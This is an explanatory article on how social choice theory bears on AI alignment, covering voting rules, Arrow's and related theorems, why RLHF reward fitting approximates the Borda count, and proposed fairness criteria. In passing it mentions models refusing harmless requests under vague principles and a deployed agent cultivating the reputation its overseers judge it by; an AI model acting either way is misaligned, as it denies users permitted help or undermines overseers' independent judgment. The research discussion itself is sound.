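# Criteria for choosing the rule that combines many people's judgments into an AI system's behavior

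## What is an aggregation rule, and why do different rules give different answers?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes many people's judgments and returns one collective result, such as a winner, a ranking, a score or a set of probabilities. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is a dictatorship, where the result is always whatever one fixed person wants. These rules are the central object of social choice theory, the study of how a group gets from its members' differing views to one decision. The field grew out of arguments about voting, such as the disagreement in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over how to pick a winner among more than two candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951.

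Researchers have begun to apply social choice theory to AI because a chatbot behaves in largely the same way towards millions of users who disagree about how it should behave. Some rule connects their judgments to its behavior, whether or not anyone chose that rule deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule purely as a mapping from inputs to results. Under that definition, two procedures that always produce the same results from the same inputs are the same rule, and a training process can amount to a voting rule that nobody wrote down. A developer can then ask which properties the rule should have. Each desired property is a criterion, and it becomes an axiom once someone states it precisely enough to prove whether a given rule satisfies it.

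### How developers set a model's shared behavior

A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, and at that stage it may produce repetitive or harmful writing. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) outlines two ways developers then use human judgment.

One way to combine people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect several responses to each of many prompts. Evaluators, the people who judge responses during training, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt by some standard such as helpfulness. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a score meant to reflect how good people find it. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

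Fitting the reward model combines many evaluators' judgments into a single set of scores. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. If the difference is d, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so equal scores give a 50 percent chance and a gap of 0.4 gives roughly 60 percent. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators firmly prefer one response and 40 just as firmly prefer the other. The best-fitting gap is about 0.4, the same as if all 100 had identical tastes and 40 of them chose the other response by mistake. The fitted scores therefore don't show whether the evaluators disagreed or made random errors. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume a single true reward that everyone's choices reflect with some noise, so when evaluators really differ, the fitting becomes a kind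 of opaque vote. They propose making the vote explicit, for instance by having a jury rank the responses to a prompt and combining the rankings by a stated rule before the fitting.

The other route is constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. People write a constitution, a list of principles for the model to follow. The model drafts a response, revises it using one principle from the list, then revises it again using another, and the developers train it on the final versions. A second model then uses some of the principles to compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model to its choices instead of human evaluators' choices. People no longer judge individual responses, but they can disagree just as much about principles, and somebody has to decide who may propose them and how to choose among them. Bai and colleagues described their first list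 as fairly ad hoc and meant for research.

The options people choose among may be responses to a prompt, candidate principles or whole models. The arithmetic of combining judgments is the same for all of them.

### Twenty-three voters and three winners

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 23 people who each rank three options, A, B and C. These could be three answers to a question about assisted dying, where one argues for a view, one sets out the arguments on each side and one declines to discuss it.

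| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an option earns one point from a voter for each option the voter ranks below it, so a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. C wins with 25 points, from six first places and thirteen second places, while B gets 24 and A gets 20.

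Instant runoff works in rounds. The option with the fewest first-place votes drops out, and each of its ballots goes to that voter's next choice. B starts with nine first-place votes, A with eight and C with six, so C drops out. Four of C's ballots go to A and two go to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.

Ranked Pairs compares options two at a time. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), a majority prefers B to C (13 to 10), and a majority prefers C to A (15 to 8). These results form a circle, called a majority cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Ranked Pairs gives priority to larger majorities, so here it discards the narrowest result, A over B. The remaining results put B over C and C over A, so B wins.

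Each option has now won once on the same ballots because the rules use different information from them. An option's Borda score is its total votes across all the two-way contests (for C, 15 against A plus 10 against B), so C's large win over A more than makes up for its modest loss to B. Instant runoff starts with first places, where C is weakest, so it eliminates C before C's large lead over A can count. Ranked Pairs keeps as many of the strong majorities as it can without creating a cycle.

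Rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which candidate C beats each of the others one to one, making C the Condorcet winner. The Borda count elects B, by 44 points to C's 38, because B loses to C by only one vote and beats D by 21 to 0. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, elects A, whom 8 voters put first and 13 put last. Theorists still disagree about whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner has the better claim to win.

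### The case of two options

Each winner above can be defended, so asking which one looks fair in a particular example does not settle much. Social choice theorists therefore mostly argue about axioms, which are general properties a rule should satisfy. Two of the most basic, anonymity and neutrality, concern equal treatment. A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same whenever two people swap their ballots, so no one's vote weighs more than another's. It is neutral if relabelling the options relabels the result in the same way, so no option gains from its name or origin.

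Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and two further conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem, the rule must also accept every possible combination of votes and respond positively, meaning that if some voters move towards an option that was tied or ahead, that option wins. Every other rule for two options therefore fails at least one of the four conditions. Giving some voters extra weight breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the default breaks neutrality, though people may want that when there is a reason to favor one side, as with the presumption of innocence. Requiring two thirds for either option, and declaring a tie otherwise, breaks positive responsiveness, because one more vote often leaves the tie in place.

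An evaluator in RLHF also compares two responses at a time, but the reward model has to place every response the language model might write on a single scale. May's theorem covers only choices between two options, so it is of limited use here, and majority rule can run into problems when there are three or more.

### Arrow's theorem

Two more axioms matter there. Pareto optimality, also known as unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two against each other.

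Leaving ties aside, the Borda count, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs all satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Pareto optimality, so these axioms don't help in choosing among them. All three rules violate independence, as the 23 ballots show, because the winner's place above another option depends on voters' opinions of a third. Instant runoff ranks its winner, A, above C, but if B moves to the bottom of every ballot and each voter's order of A and C stays the same, C beats A by 15 to 8. Under the Borda count, moving A to the bottom in the same way puts B above the original winner, C. Under Ranked Pairs, moving C to the bottom puts A above the original winner, B.

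Arrow proved that this is no accident of three badly designed rules. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule must

- accept every possible set of individual rankings,
- always return a proper ranking, ties allowed, with no cycles,
- respect unanimous preferences,
- satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and
- not be a dictatorship.

No rule meets all five conditions, though pairwise majority voting meets every one except the ban on cycles. The list does not include anonymity, because Arrow needed only the far weaker condition that no single person always gets their way. Mishra (2023) observes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that a rule giving all power to two evaluators and ignoring everyone else would meet this condition.

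Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions avoids the impossibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rules that become possible in each case.

| Condition given up | Example of what becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Every set of rankings allowed | Pairwise majority voting, if preferences are of a kind that cannot produce cycles |
| No cycles | Pairwise majority voting, cycles included |
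| Unanimity | A ranking fixed in advance, whatever people think |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Borda count, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs |
| No dictator | One person's ranking |

Nobody would want a chatbot to follow a ranking fixed regardless of what anyone thinks, or the opinions of a single evaluator. A more interesting option is to assume that people's rankings follow some pattern. If the options can be ordered from left to right so that each person has a favorite point and likes options less the further they lie from it, majority cycles cannot occur. Preferences over tax rates may well fit this pattern. Answers to an open-ended question differ in tone, length, caution and political slant, so there is less reason to expect preferences over them to fit on a single line. Cycles may still be rare in practice. They become probable in large groups if every combination of rankings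 is equally likely, but much less so under even small systematic departures from that assumption. A developer who relies on cycles being rare still needs a plan for the prompts where one occurs.

Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF. Any rule for combining evaluators' rankings that is transitive (free of cycles), unanimous and independent must give all the power to one evaluator, and he concludes that no unique voting rule exists for training a model democratically. He asks developers to publish the rule they use, which is sensible, since two companies with identical evaluators could end up with different models only because they combined the rankings differently. But his conclusion is only as strong as the case for requiring independence, the condition theorists have been most willing to drop. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson of the literature to be that independence must be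 weakened, which leaves many usable rules.

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. His framework leaves out how strongly each person feels and how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's. If those strengths are measured in numbers that are comparable between people, some rules satisfy the counterparts of all his conditions. Reward scores in standard RLHF look like such numbers, but they come from choices between pairs of responses. Those choices show which response an evaluator preferred but not how much the difference mattered to them.

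### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

So far we have assumed that everyone votes honestly. A rule is strategyproof if no one can get a better result by misreporting their view, and the Borda count is not. In the 23-ballot example, with ties broken alphabetically, C beats B by 25 points to 24. But one of the nine voters who prefer B, then C, then A can make B win by submitting the ranking B, A, C instead. This moves a point from C to A, which is too far behind to win, and B wins the tie-break at 24 points each.

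Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking under any rule that picks exactly one winner from rankings, accepts every possible set of rankings, allows at least three different options to win and is not a dictatorship. The theorem does not cover majority voting between two options, because only two options can win. It also excludes dictatorship, where misreporting never helps because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters. Rules that may return several winners at once are outside the theorem as well.

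The theorem guarantees only that some voter, in some situation, could gain by lying. To do so, the voter needs a fair idea of how others will vote and must work out which lie would help, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often have neither the information nor the computing power. How much these obstacles reduce strategic voting in AI training depends on who the evaluators are and what they can see.

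### What choosing a rule involves

With two options, a developer who accepts May's conditions must use majority rule. With three or more, every rule lacks some property that people have thought a fair rule should have, so choosing a rule means choosing which criteria to give up. In the 23-voter example, Borda elects C although 13 voters prefer B to C, Ranked Pairs elects B although 12 prefer A to B, and instant runoff elects A although 15 prefer the already eliminated C to A. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), and Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* makes the same point about the choice of method. Mathematics can show which criteria each rule violates, but not which violations are acceptable for an AI system, where the voters may be hired evaluators and the options may come from the model itself.

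## Which aggregation rules do current training methods already apply?

Developers who fit a reward model already apply an aggregation rule, and the loss function (the quantity that fitting minimizes) determines which one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that this happens even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. In standard RLHF the rule is close to the Borda count, but one common way of preparing the data changes it to Copeland's rule.

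### Why fitting a reward model resembles a Borda count

Write r(y) for the score of response y and σ(d) for the Bradley-Terry formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. That amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which adds up, over all comparisons,

log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)))).

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Fitting therefore adjusts the scores most in response to comparisons that the current scores get badly wrong.

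For a single pair of responses, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of evaluators who prefer the first response. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) stress in *Differential Voting* that this gap always favors the majority's choice, but that the same loss need not follow majorities when there are more than two responses. A single set of scores must then fit every pair, and the best gaps for different pairs can conflict.

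*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the fitting in that case, assuming unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can take any value. It defines Borda(y) as the chance that a random evaluator prefers y to a response drawn at random from the distribution that supplies the candidates. This is the Borda count expressed as an average win rate instead of points. The paper proves that the scores with the smallest loss rank the responses exactly by Borda(y).

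The proof is short:

1. Take the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y), the score of one response. It equals the probability of sampling y, multiplied by the difference between the win rate the scores predict for y and the win rate y actually has.
2. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so the two win rates are equal. In symbols, the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the sampled responses z equals Borda(y).
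3. Call that average f(r(y)). The function f is the same for every response, and it rises strictly as the score rises. A response with a higher Borda(y) must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse.

The 23 voters from the assisted-dying example show what this means. Fitting the model to their ballots gives A a score of −0.17, B 0.06 and C 0.12, which is the Borda order (20, 24 and 25 points). The predictions for individual pairs are all off:

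| Contest | Share who actually prefer the first | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 65% | 57% |
| A against B | 52% | 44% |
| B against C | 57% | 49% |

The reward model understates each majority in the cycle by eight points, because no single scale can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The errors cancel for each option, so the model gets each option's average win rate right. But it predicts that a narrow majority prefers C to B, when 13 of the 23 prefer B.

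The result is much older than RLHF. Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in 1929 and used it to analyze the 1924 New York chess tournament, according to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026), and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Zermelo and credit the version closest to their theorem to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) later brought the result to RLHF and extended it to "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model cannot see, such as the evaluator's identity or the instructions the evaluator was following.

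Real training does not meet the theorem's ideal conditions. Evaluators compare only a few of the possible responses, and the result depends on which ones the developers sample. The reward model must also use one set of parameters for all prompts, so its scores for different responses cannot be set independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that no reward model linear in fixed features of the responses can reproduce the Borda count in general, and that the standard fit of such a model can contradict a unanimous preference. The theorem therefore describes a tendency of the fitting, and a given reward model may depart from it.

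### What majority labels change

Several evaluators sometimes judge the same pair of responses and disagree. Developers can keep the split, for example by recording that 60 percent preferred the first response, or replace it with a single label for the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects use the single label because they regard the minority's answers as noise.

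This step changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Every win rate becomes 1 or 0, so the average in the Borda formula becomes the share of other responses that y beats by majority. A majority of 51 percent therefore counts the same as one of 99 percent.

On the 23 ballots, each option wins one contest and loses one, so the reward model gives all three the same score. The contrast is clearer in the 21-voter election, where the Borda count picks B although C beats every other candidate one-on-one. From the same ballots, B gets the highest score if developers keep the split votes, and C does if they use majority labels, because C wins all three of its contests.

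Majority labels suit questions where evaluators share a standard but sometimes make mistakes, because a majority of several careful people will usually be right more often than one of them. They suit questions of values less well, because the data then don't record the views of a minority, even one of 40 percent. However, Copeland's rule always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, which the Borda count sometimes fails to do. A developer could reasonably want that property, but should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of cleaning the data.

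An and colleagues propose choosing the rule deliberately by designing a loss function for it. Their Copeland loss levels off once the scores clearly put one response ahead, so widening the lead barely reduces the loss. Another of their losses approximates Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. They have tested these losses only in small synthetic experiments, and their proofs cover the ideal minimum, not what training would reach in practice.

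### From scores to the model's answers

When developers train the language model against these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called the base model. Halpern and colleagues give the solution if this training works perfectly. The new probability of a response is

base probability × e^(β × score),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model.

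Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the base model gives them equally often, and evaluators prefer the first by 60 to 40, so the reward model's scores differ by about 0.4. At β = 1, the trained model gives the first response 60 percent of the time, which matches the evaluators. At β = 5 it does so 88 percent of the time, and at β = 10, 98 percent. The model then gives nearly everyone the same answer although people are divided, which is called preference collapse. This can happen without any error in the reward model, whose score gap here reflects the 60–40 split exactly.

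Collapse also magnifies the aggregation rule's errors and narrow decisions. With the 23 voters, equal base probabilities and β at 50, C gets 95 percent of the responses and B gets 5 percent, although C led B by only one Borda point. Majority labels worsen this because, for a pair considered on its own, no finite score gap best fits a label of 1 or 0. Fitting keeps pushing the two scores apart until a penalty on large scores or early stopping halts it, so even a modest β can produce near-certainty.

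The trained model's answers also depend on the base model. If the base model gives A 90 percent of the time and B and C 5 percent each, then with β at 1 the trained model still gives A 87 percent of the time, although A has the lowest Borda score. Only the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one follows the Borda order. The developer chooses β without input from the evaluators, and raising it reduces the base model's influence but also the variety of the answers.

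Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Stanford's chapter shows that under ideal conditions DPO raises and lowers responses in the same Borda order. It says the match can fail in practice, for example when developers sample long or controversial responses more often or give different pairs to different groups of evaluators. The chapter also lists cyclic preferences as a reason, but in the ideal case the proof above doesn't assume that preferences are free of cycles, and the 23 ballots come out in Borda order even though their preferences are cyclic.

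### How a constitution aggregates

Halpern and colleagues observe that a written constitution moves the combining of judgments up one level, to the choice of principles. Someone or something still has to settle the cases where those principles conflict. For example, a principle favoring frank answers will conflict with one favoring caution on a question about drug doses. If the constitution doesn't rank them, the model that applies them has to choose between them.

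Part of the aggregation may also happen when developers fit a reward model to comparisons that another model made using the principles. If the reward model's input omits the principle used for each comparison, that principle is hidden context in the sense of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their theorem then applies with principles in place of voters, and a principle used for more comparisons gets more weight.

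Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar mixture, using a public dataset in which evaluators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then checked how often each preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The helpfulness model did so 52 percent of the time, the harmlessness model 4 percent and the combined model 25 percent. The result shows that pooling settles conflicts between standards without anyone deciding how often each should win. It doesn't prove that the combined model applied the Borda count, since many ways of pooling the data would give a rate between 4 and 52 percent.

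### Is the Borda count a good rule to have ended up with?

Defenders of the Borda count usually argue that it rewards broad acceptability. A response scores well if most people prefer it to most alternatives, and badly if a large group ranks it last. When a system has to serve everyone with one behavior, a widely acceptable compromise may be better than the favorite of a narrow majority.

The usual objection is that this produces bland answers. Suppose C in the 23-voter example is the response that declines to discuss assisted dying. C wins because of its second-place rankings, although most people would rather have B, which sets out the arguments on each side. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues give a smaller example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Three people rank blue first, red second and green last, and two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins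 by 7 points to 6 for blue, although a majority put blue first. A defender can reply that red is nobody's last choice while blue is last for two people, but red's win depends on green, which everyone ranks below red. Without green on the list, blue wins by 3 to 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show in a simulation how heavily the rule can penalize a response that divides people. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the evaluators valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Each option's average value therefore equaled its number, but the fitted scores dropped sharply at 0.8. The scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 the same as one at 0.4.

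Eric Maskin, an economist at Harvard, defends the Borda count because it registers how strongly people feel. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, he argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it forbids rules from using that information. His weaker condition lets the collective ranking of two options depend on how each person ranks them and how many other options that person places between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several others that virtually all voting rules meet. This is a strong argument for the rule that RLHF approximates, provided the number of options in between is a fair measure of strength of feeling, but with AI responses that number depends partly on what the model happened to write.

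With only two options, there are none ranked between them to count, so the result doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. These students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while the low-income minority badly needs the information. If the groups split 80 to 20, the information loses, however much it matters to the minority. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit if it sees only choices between pairs and returns a definite score for each response. Asking people how strongly they feel would supply the missing information, but the researchers warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

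## Which criteria have been proposed, and how do they differ from criteria for elections?

Whether the Borda count suits AI depends on what a good rule should do. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several lists of criteria that would make this question more precise. For most of these lists, they started with the axioms of voting theory and considered which still make sense for AI.

### Axioms from voting theory

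Voting theorists have studied far more axioms than a developer could use, and some matter only in particular settings. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of false-name-proofness, which means that nobody gains by taking part several times under different accounts. It matters for an online vote but not for a faculty meeting where people raise their hands.

They discuss three concepts that may matter for AI. Independence of clones requires that adding a near-copy of one option never changes whether another option wins. Two chatbot responses are often near-copies of each other, which is rarely true of two restaurants. Strategic voting is a concern because developers cannot take ratings at face value if raters benefit from exaggerating. They question anonymity, which requires counting all evaluators equally, since a developer might have reason to give experienced evaluators more weight.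 They also ask whether democratic norms for voting apply to AI at all, and leave the question open.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, adapt three voting axioms to reward models. A voting axiom usually describes a winner chosen from options that everyone has ranked. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, on behalf of people who were not asked for their judgments. An axiom for reward models must therefore apply to scores and distinguish the responses and people in the training data from all possible ones.

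In their model, each response (together with its prompt) is a list of numbers that describe its features, and each person gives each feature a weight. A person's score for a response is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights. The rule, f, also scores every response. The evaluators are a sample from a larger population, and a margin ε (epsilon) sets aside differences too small to matter. For any two responses a and b, the axioms become:

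- Unanimity: if everyone in the population scores a above b by more than ε, then f(a) − f(b) > ε.
- Condorcet consistency: if people score a above b by more than ε on average, then f(a) − f(b) > ε.
- Consistency: if f scores a above b by more than ε when fitted to any sufficiently large part of the population, it also does so when fitted to the whole population.

The third criterion comes from the axiom that if separate groups of voters would each elect the same winner, they should still elect that winner when they vote together. The Borda count satisfies this axiom because points from separate groups add up. Every rule passes the new criterion as worded, because the whole population is one of its own parts, so the wording needs a small correction.

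A bigger problem is that the new Condorcet axiom doesn't describe majority preference. Suppose 60 people score a above b by 0.1, and 40 people score b above a by 1. A majority prefers a, but the average gap is 0.34 in favor of b, so the axiom requires the rule to put b first for any margin up to 0.34. With ε at zero, the axiom amounts to ranking responses by average benefit. For the college-advice chatbot, it would favor including the Pell Grant information whenever each low-income student gains more than four times what each of the others loses. This may well be a better criterion than majority preference for such a chatbot, but it is harder to check, because evaluators' choices between pairs can leave average benefit unknown.

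A third approach applies the axioms to the finished system, however the developer trained it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, write an AI system as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is the prompt, Y is the response and each P is what one stakeholder has said they want. For a fixed prompt, this is a social choice function with stakeholders as the voters and possible responses as the candidates. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want it to feature them prominently. Many current systems offer no such input, which Bachmann and colleagues suggest one could see as an even more extreme form of dictatorship.

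For such a system, unanimity means that it should not give a response if everyone prefers another response it could have given. Pareto efficiency is stricter, because it also rules out a response when an alternative is better for one person and no worse for anyone else. The majority version rules out a response whenever most people prefer an alternative, which can be impossible to satisfy. If all three answers about assisted dying are available, the majority cycle among the 23 voters means that a majority prefers some other answer to whichever one the system gives, so every possible response violates the axiom. In such cases a system can at best violate it as rarely as possible.

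### Criteria for what a model is trained on

A rule could satisfy all these axioms and still produce a constitution too vague to guide a model. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) therefore proposes six criteria for judging the alignment target, which is the data that developers turn into a training objective, such as a constitution or a set of comparisons. Three of the criteria are about steering the model and three are about politics.

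To steer well, a target should be fine-grained, generalizable and scalable. A fine-grained target specifies what matters in particular situations. People who become parents or doctors develop values specific to those roles, and a short list of principles misses them. Klingefjord and colleagues blame vague principles when models promote diversity where it is out of place or refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. They concede that it could work to tell a model to do whatever is wise and rely on what it has already learned, but nobody could then know what the model's values were. A generalizable target contains values that also help in new situations, including ones no human has faced, such as talking with hundreds of millions of people.

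Klingefjord and colleagues use "scalable" to mean that the values should get better as more people contribute, whereas the word usually means that a procedure still works with very many people or options. They argue that voting is not scalable in this sense, because the largest votes tend to offer the fewest options and the result drifts towards average opinion. Their criterion assumes that some values are better than others, regardless of how many people hold them. Voting theorists need not assume this, and many chatbot users might not accept it.

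The political criteria require a target to be robust, legitimate and auditable. A robust target is hard for a resourceful outsider to influence, though Klingefjord and colleagues concentrate on slogans and factional pressure and leave hacking for later work. A legitimate target contains values that the people affected recognize and endorse. Klingefjord and colleagues note that theorists sometimes divide legitimacy into two parts: whether the process consulted the right people and counted them properly, and whether its results compare well with those of other processes. Voting does well on the first part but collects little detail, while court opinions are detailed but come from a small elite. An auditable target lets anyone trace a response to the values behind it, and those values to the people who supplied them.

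These criteria cover things the axioms leave out, but nobody can prove that a rule is legitimate the way they can prove it is anonymous. Klingefjord and colleagues treat the criteria as matters of degree and assess some of them by asking participants. They also designed the moral graph, the method they judge promising on all six criteria, which records which values people consider wiser in which situations. Someone with a different method in mind might have chosen different criteria.

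An and Du offer a list that combines both kinds. They say that the properties people commonly want from alignment include:

- majority responsiveness, or respect for strong majority preferences;
- minority protection, so that the rule doesn't systematically erase minority views;
- monotonicity and consistency as more feedback arrives;
- robustness to manipulation and to distribution shift, where the people or prompts differ from those in training;
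- transparency about which trade-off the system makes.

The list includes no method for reconciling its items. For example, if 60 percent of people want one answer to a question and 40 percent want another, always giving the first answer follows the majority but leaves the minority with no influence on the result.

### Where the lists overlap

None of these works proposes anonymity, neutrality, scalability, explainability and resistance to manipulation together as criteria for choosing the rule. An and Du's review comes closest, since it includes all five, but in different parts and for different purposes.

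| Criterion | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Conitzer and colleagues and Bachmann and colleagues discuss it and question whether it suits AI. An and Du recommend building it into voting rules that a neural network learns. |
| Neutrality | An and Du treat it the same way. |
| Scalability | Klingefjord and colleagues want better values from more people. An and Du are concerned that some attractive rules take too long to compute. |
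| Explainability | Klingefjord and colleagues call it auditability. An and Du want openness about trade-offs, and explanations of learned voting rules. |
| Resistance to manipulation | Conitzer and colleagues, Klingefjord and colleagues and An and Du all want it. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing than in elections. |

Anyone who uses these five as a checklist is therefore making their own selection and needs to justify it. The five leave out protection of minorities and respect for unanimous and majority judgments, the latter of which most of the lists include in some form. Proponents also disagree about which criteria should come first.

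### How the setting differs from an election

Many of the disagreements come from the ways that choosing an AI system's behavior differs from holding an election. Dai and Fleisig compare the two directly, and the other works add more differences.

| | Election | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | Any response the model could write to any prompt |
| Ballots | Each voter can judge the whole list | Each evaluator compares a few responses |
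| Result | A winner, or a fixed number of winners | A score for any response, including ones nobody has judged |
| Frequency | One decision at a time | A new decision with every prompt |
| Voters | People with a legal right to vote | Often people hired for the task |
| Source of the rule | Law | The developer's choice |

Neutrality, which requires a rule to ignore the options' labels, guarantees less when a model writes the options, because the result still depends on which responses the model writes and how many versions of each. Independence of clones becomes more important for the same reason, and the Borda count badly violates it. Elections can have clones too, but seldom many, and parties have reasons to withdraw one.

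A thousand possible responses to one prompt make 499,500 pairs, and evaluators will judge only a few of them, so it is hard to tell whether a rule respects majorities. Developers choose the prompts and often have no plan for which evaluators judge which pairs. A Condorcet winner may exist without anyone being able to identify it. How well a rule works with little information therefore matters much more than in an election. Anonymity also guarantees less, because the usual loss function adds up comparisons, so a person who submits 500 has far more influence than one who submits five.

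Dai and Fleisig drop two election criteria because they see no clear way to translate them to a reward model, which doesn't pick a winner. Resolvability requires that a rule not produce ties, and the majority criterion requires that an option most voters rank first win. Ties do little harm here, because the model can give each of two equally good answers half the time. Losing the majority criterion matters more. Bachmann and colleagues keep it by applying it to pairs of responses, but this leads to the problem of cycles. How well the scores carry over to new responses matters more here than in an election. According to Dai and Fleisig, research on RLHF has focused almost entirely on this and has neglected how to combine the views of people who disagree.

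Choosing a constitution is different again, because the result is a set of principles. Bachmann and colleagues compare it to electing a committee, for which voting theorists have developed criteria of proportional representation. Unlike a single winner, a list of ten principles could be shared among groups by including some that matter mainly to a minority.

Repetition also strengthens the case for proportionality. If the same 60 percent of people outvote the same 40 percent on a thousand political questions, majority rule gives the minority nothing on any of them. Bachmann and colleagues borrow the idea of temporal fairness, which concerns how a series of decisions treats people overall. Under one version, a group making up a given share of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least that share of the decisions. In their example, the chatbot would fail if it repeatedly left out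 a university that offered suitable courses. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reports a related axiom, group preference matching, which requires the model's responses to reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to its share of the population. The earlier model that gives two answers 60 and 40 percent of the time, matching evaluators' preferences, is a simple case.

The questions also vary far more than those put to voters. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued in 1992 that the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might demand majority rule. They contrast choosing the best way to explain a math problem with choosing the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory. Users can prefer different explanations, and a system could adapt to each user, but some judgments have to apply to everyone. So there may be no single right list of criteria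 even for one chatbot.

Researchers disagree about how much strategyproofness matters in this setting. Dai and Fleisig think it matters less when there are very many options and the result is a set of scores, because one person can change little. They cite work on a simpler kind of learned model in which about 10 percent of evaluators had to coordinate to have a substantial effect. That is reassuring for a public vote, but in a pool of 40 hired evaluators, 10 percent is only four people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes recent work on a training method designed around the threat of manipulation.

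A deployed system can also influence the people who judge it. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) models people who jointly decide whether to authorize an AI agent, and notes that the agent can cultivate the reputation on which they base their decision. Politicians also try to influence voters, but a chatbot may talk every day with the people who judge it. An axiom about whether voters report their views honestly doesn't cover this, since people could sincerely report views that the system had shaped.

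Elections give each person one vote because the result will govern the voters. Hired evaluators stand in for other people, so this argument for anonymity doesn't apply to them directly, and it matters more that they resemble those people than that each has equal weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling the judgments of unrepresentative contractors does not produce society's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers have recruited evaluators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest sampling to represent a population, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect their representatives. Hired evaluators may also do the job badly. Dai and Fleisig think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common than deliberate strategy.

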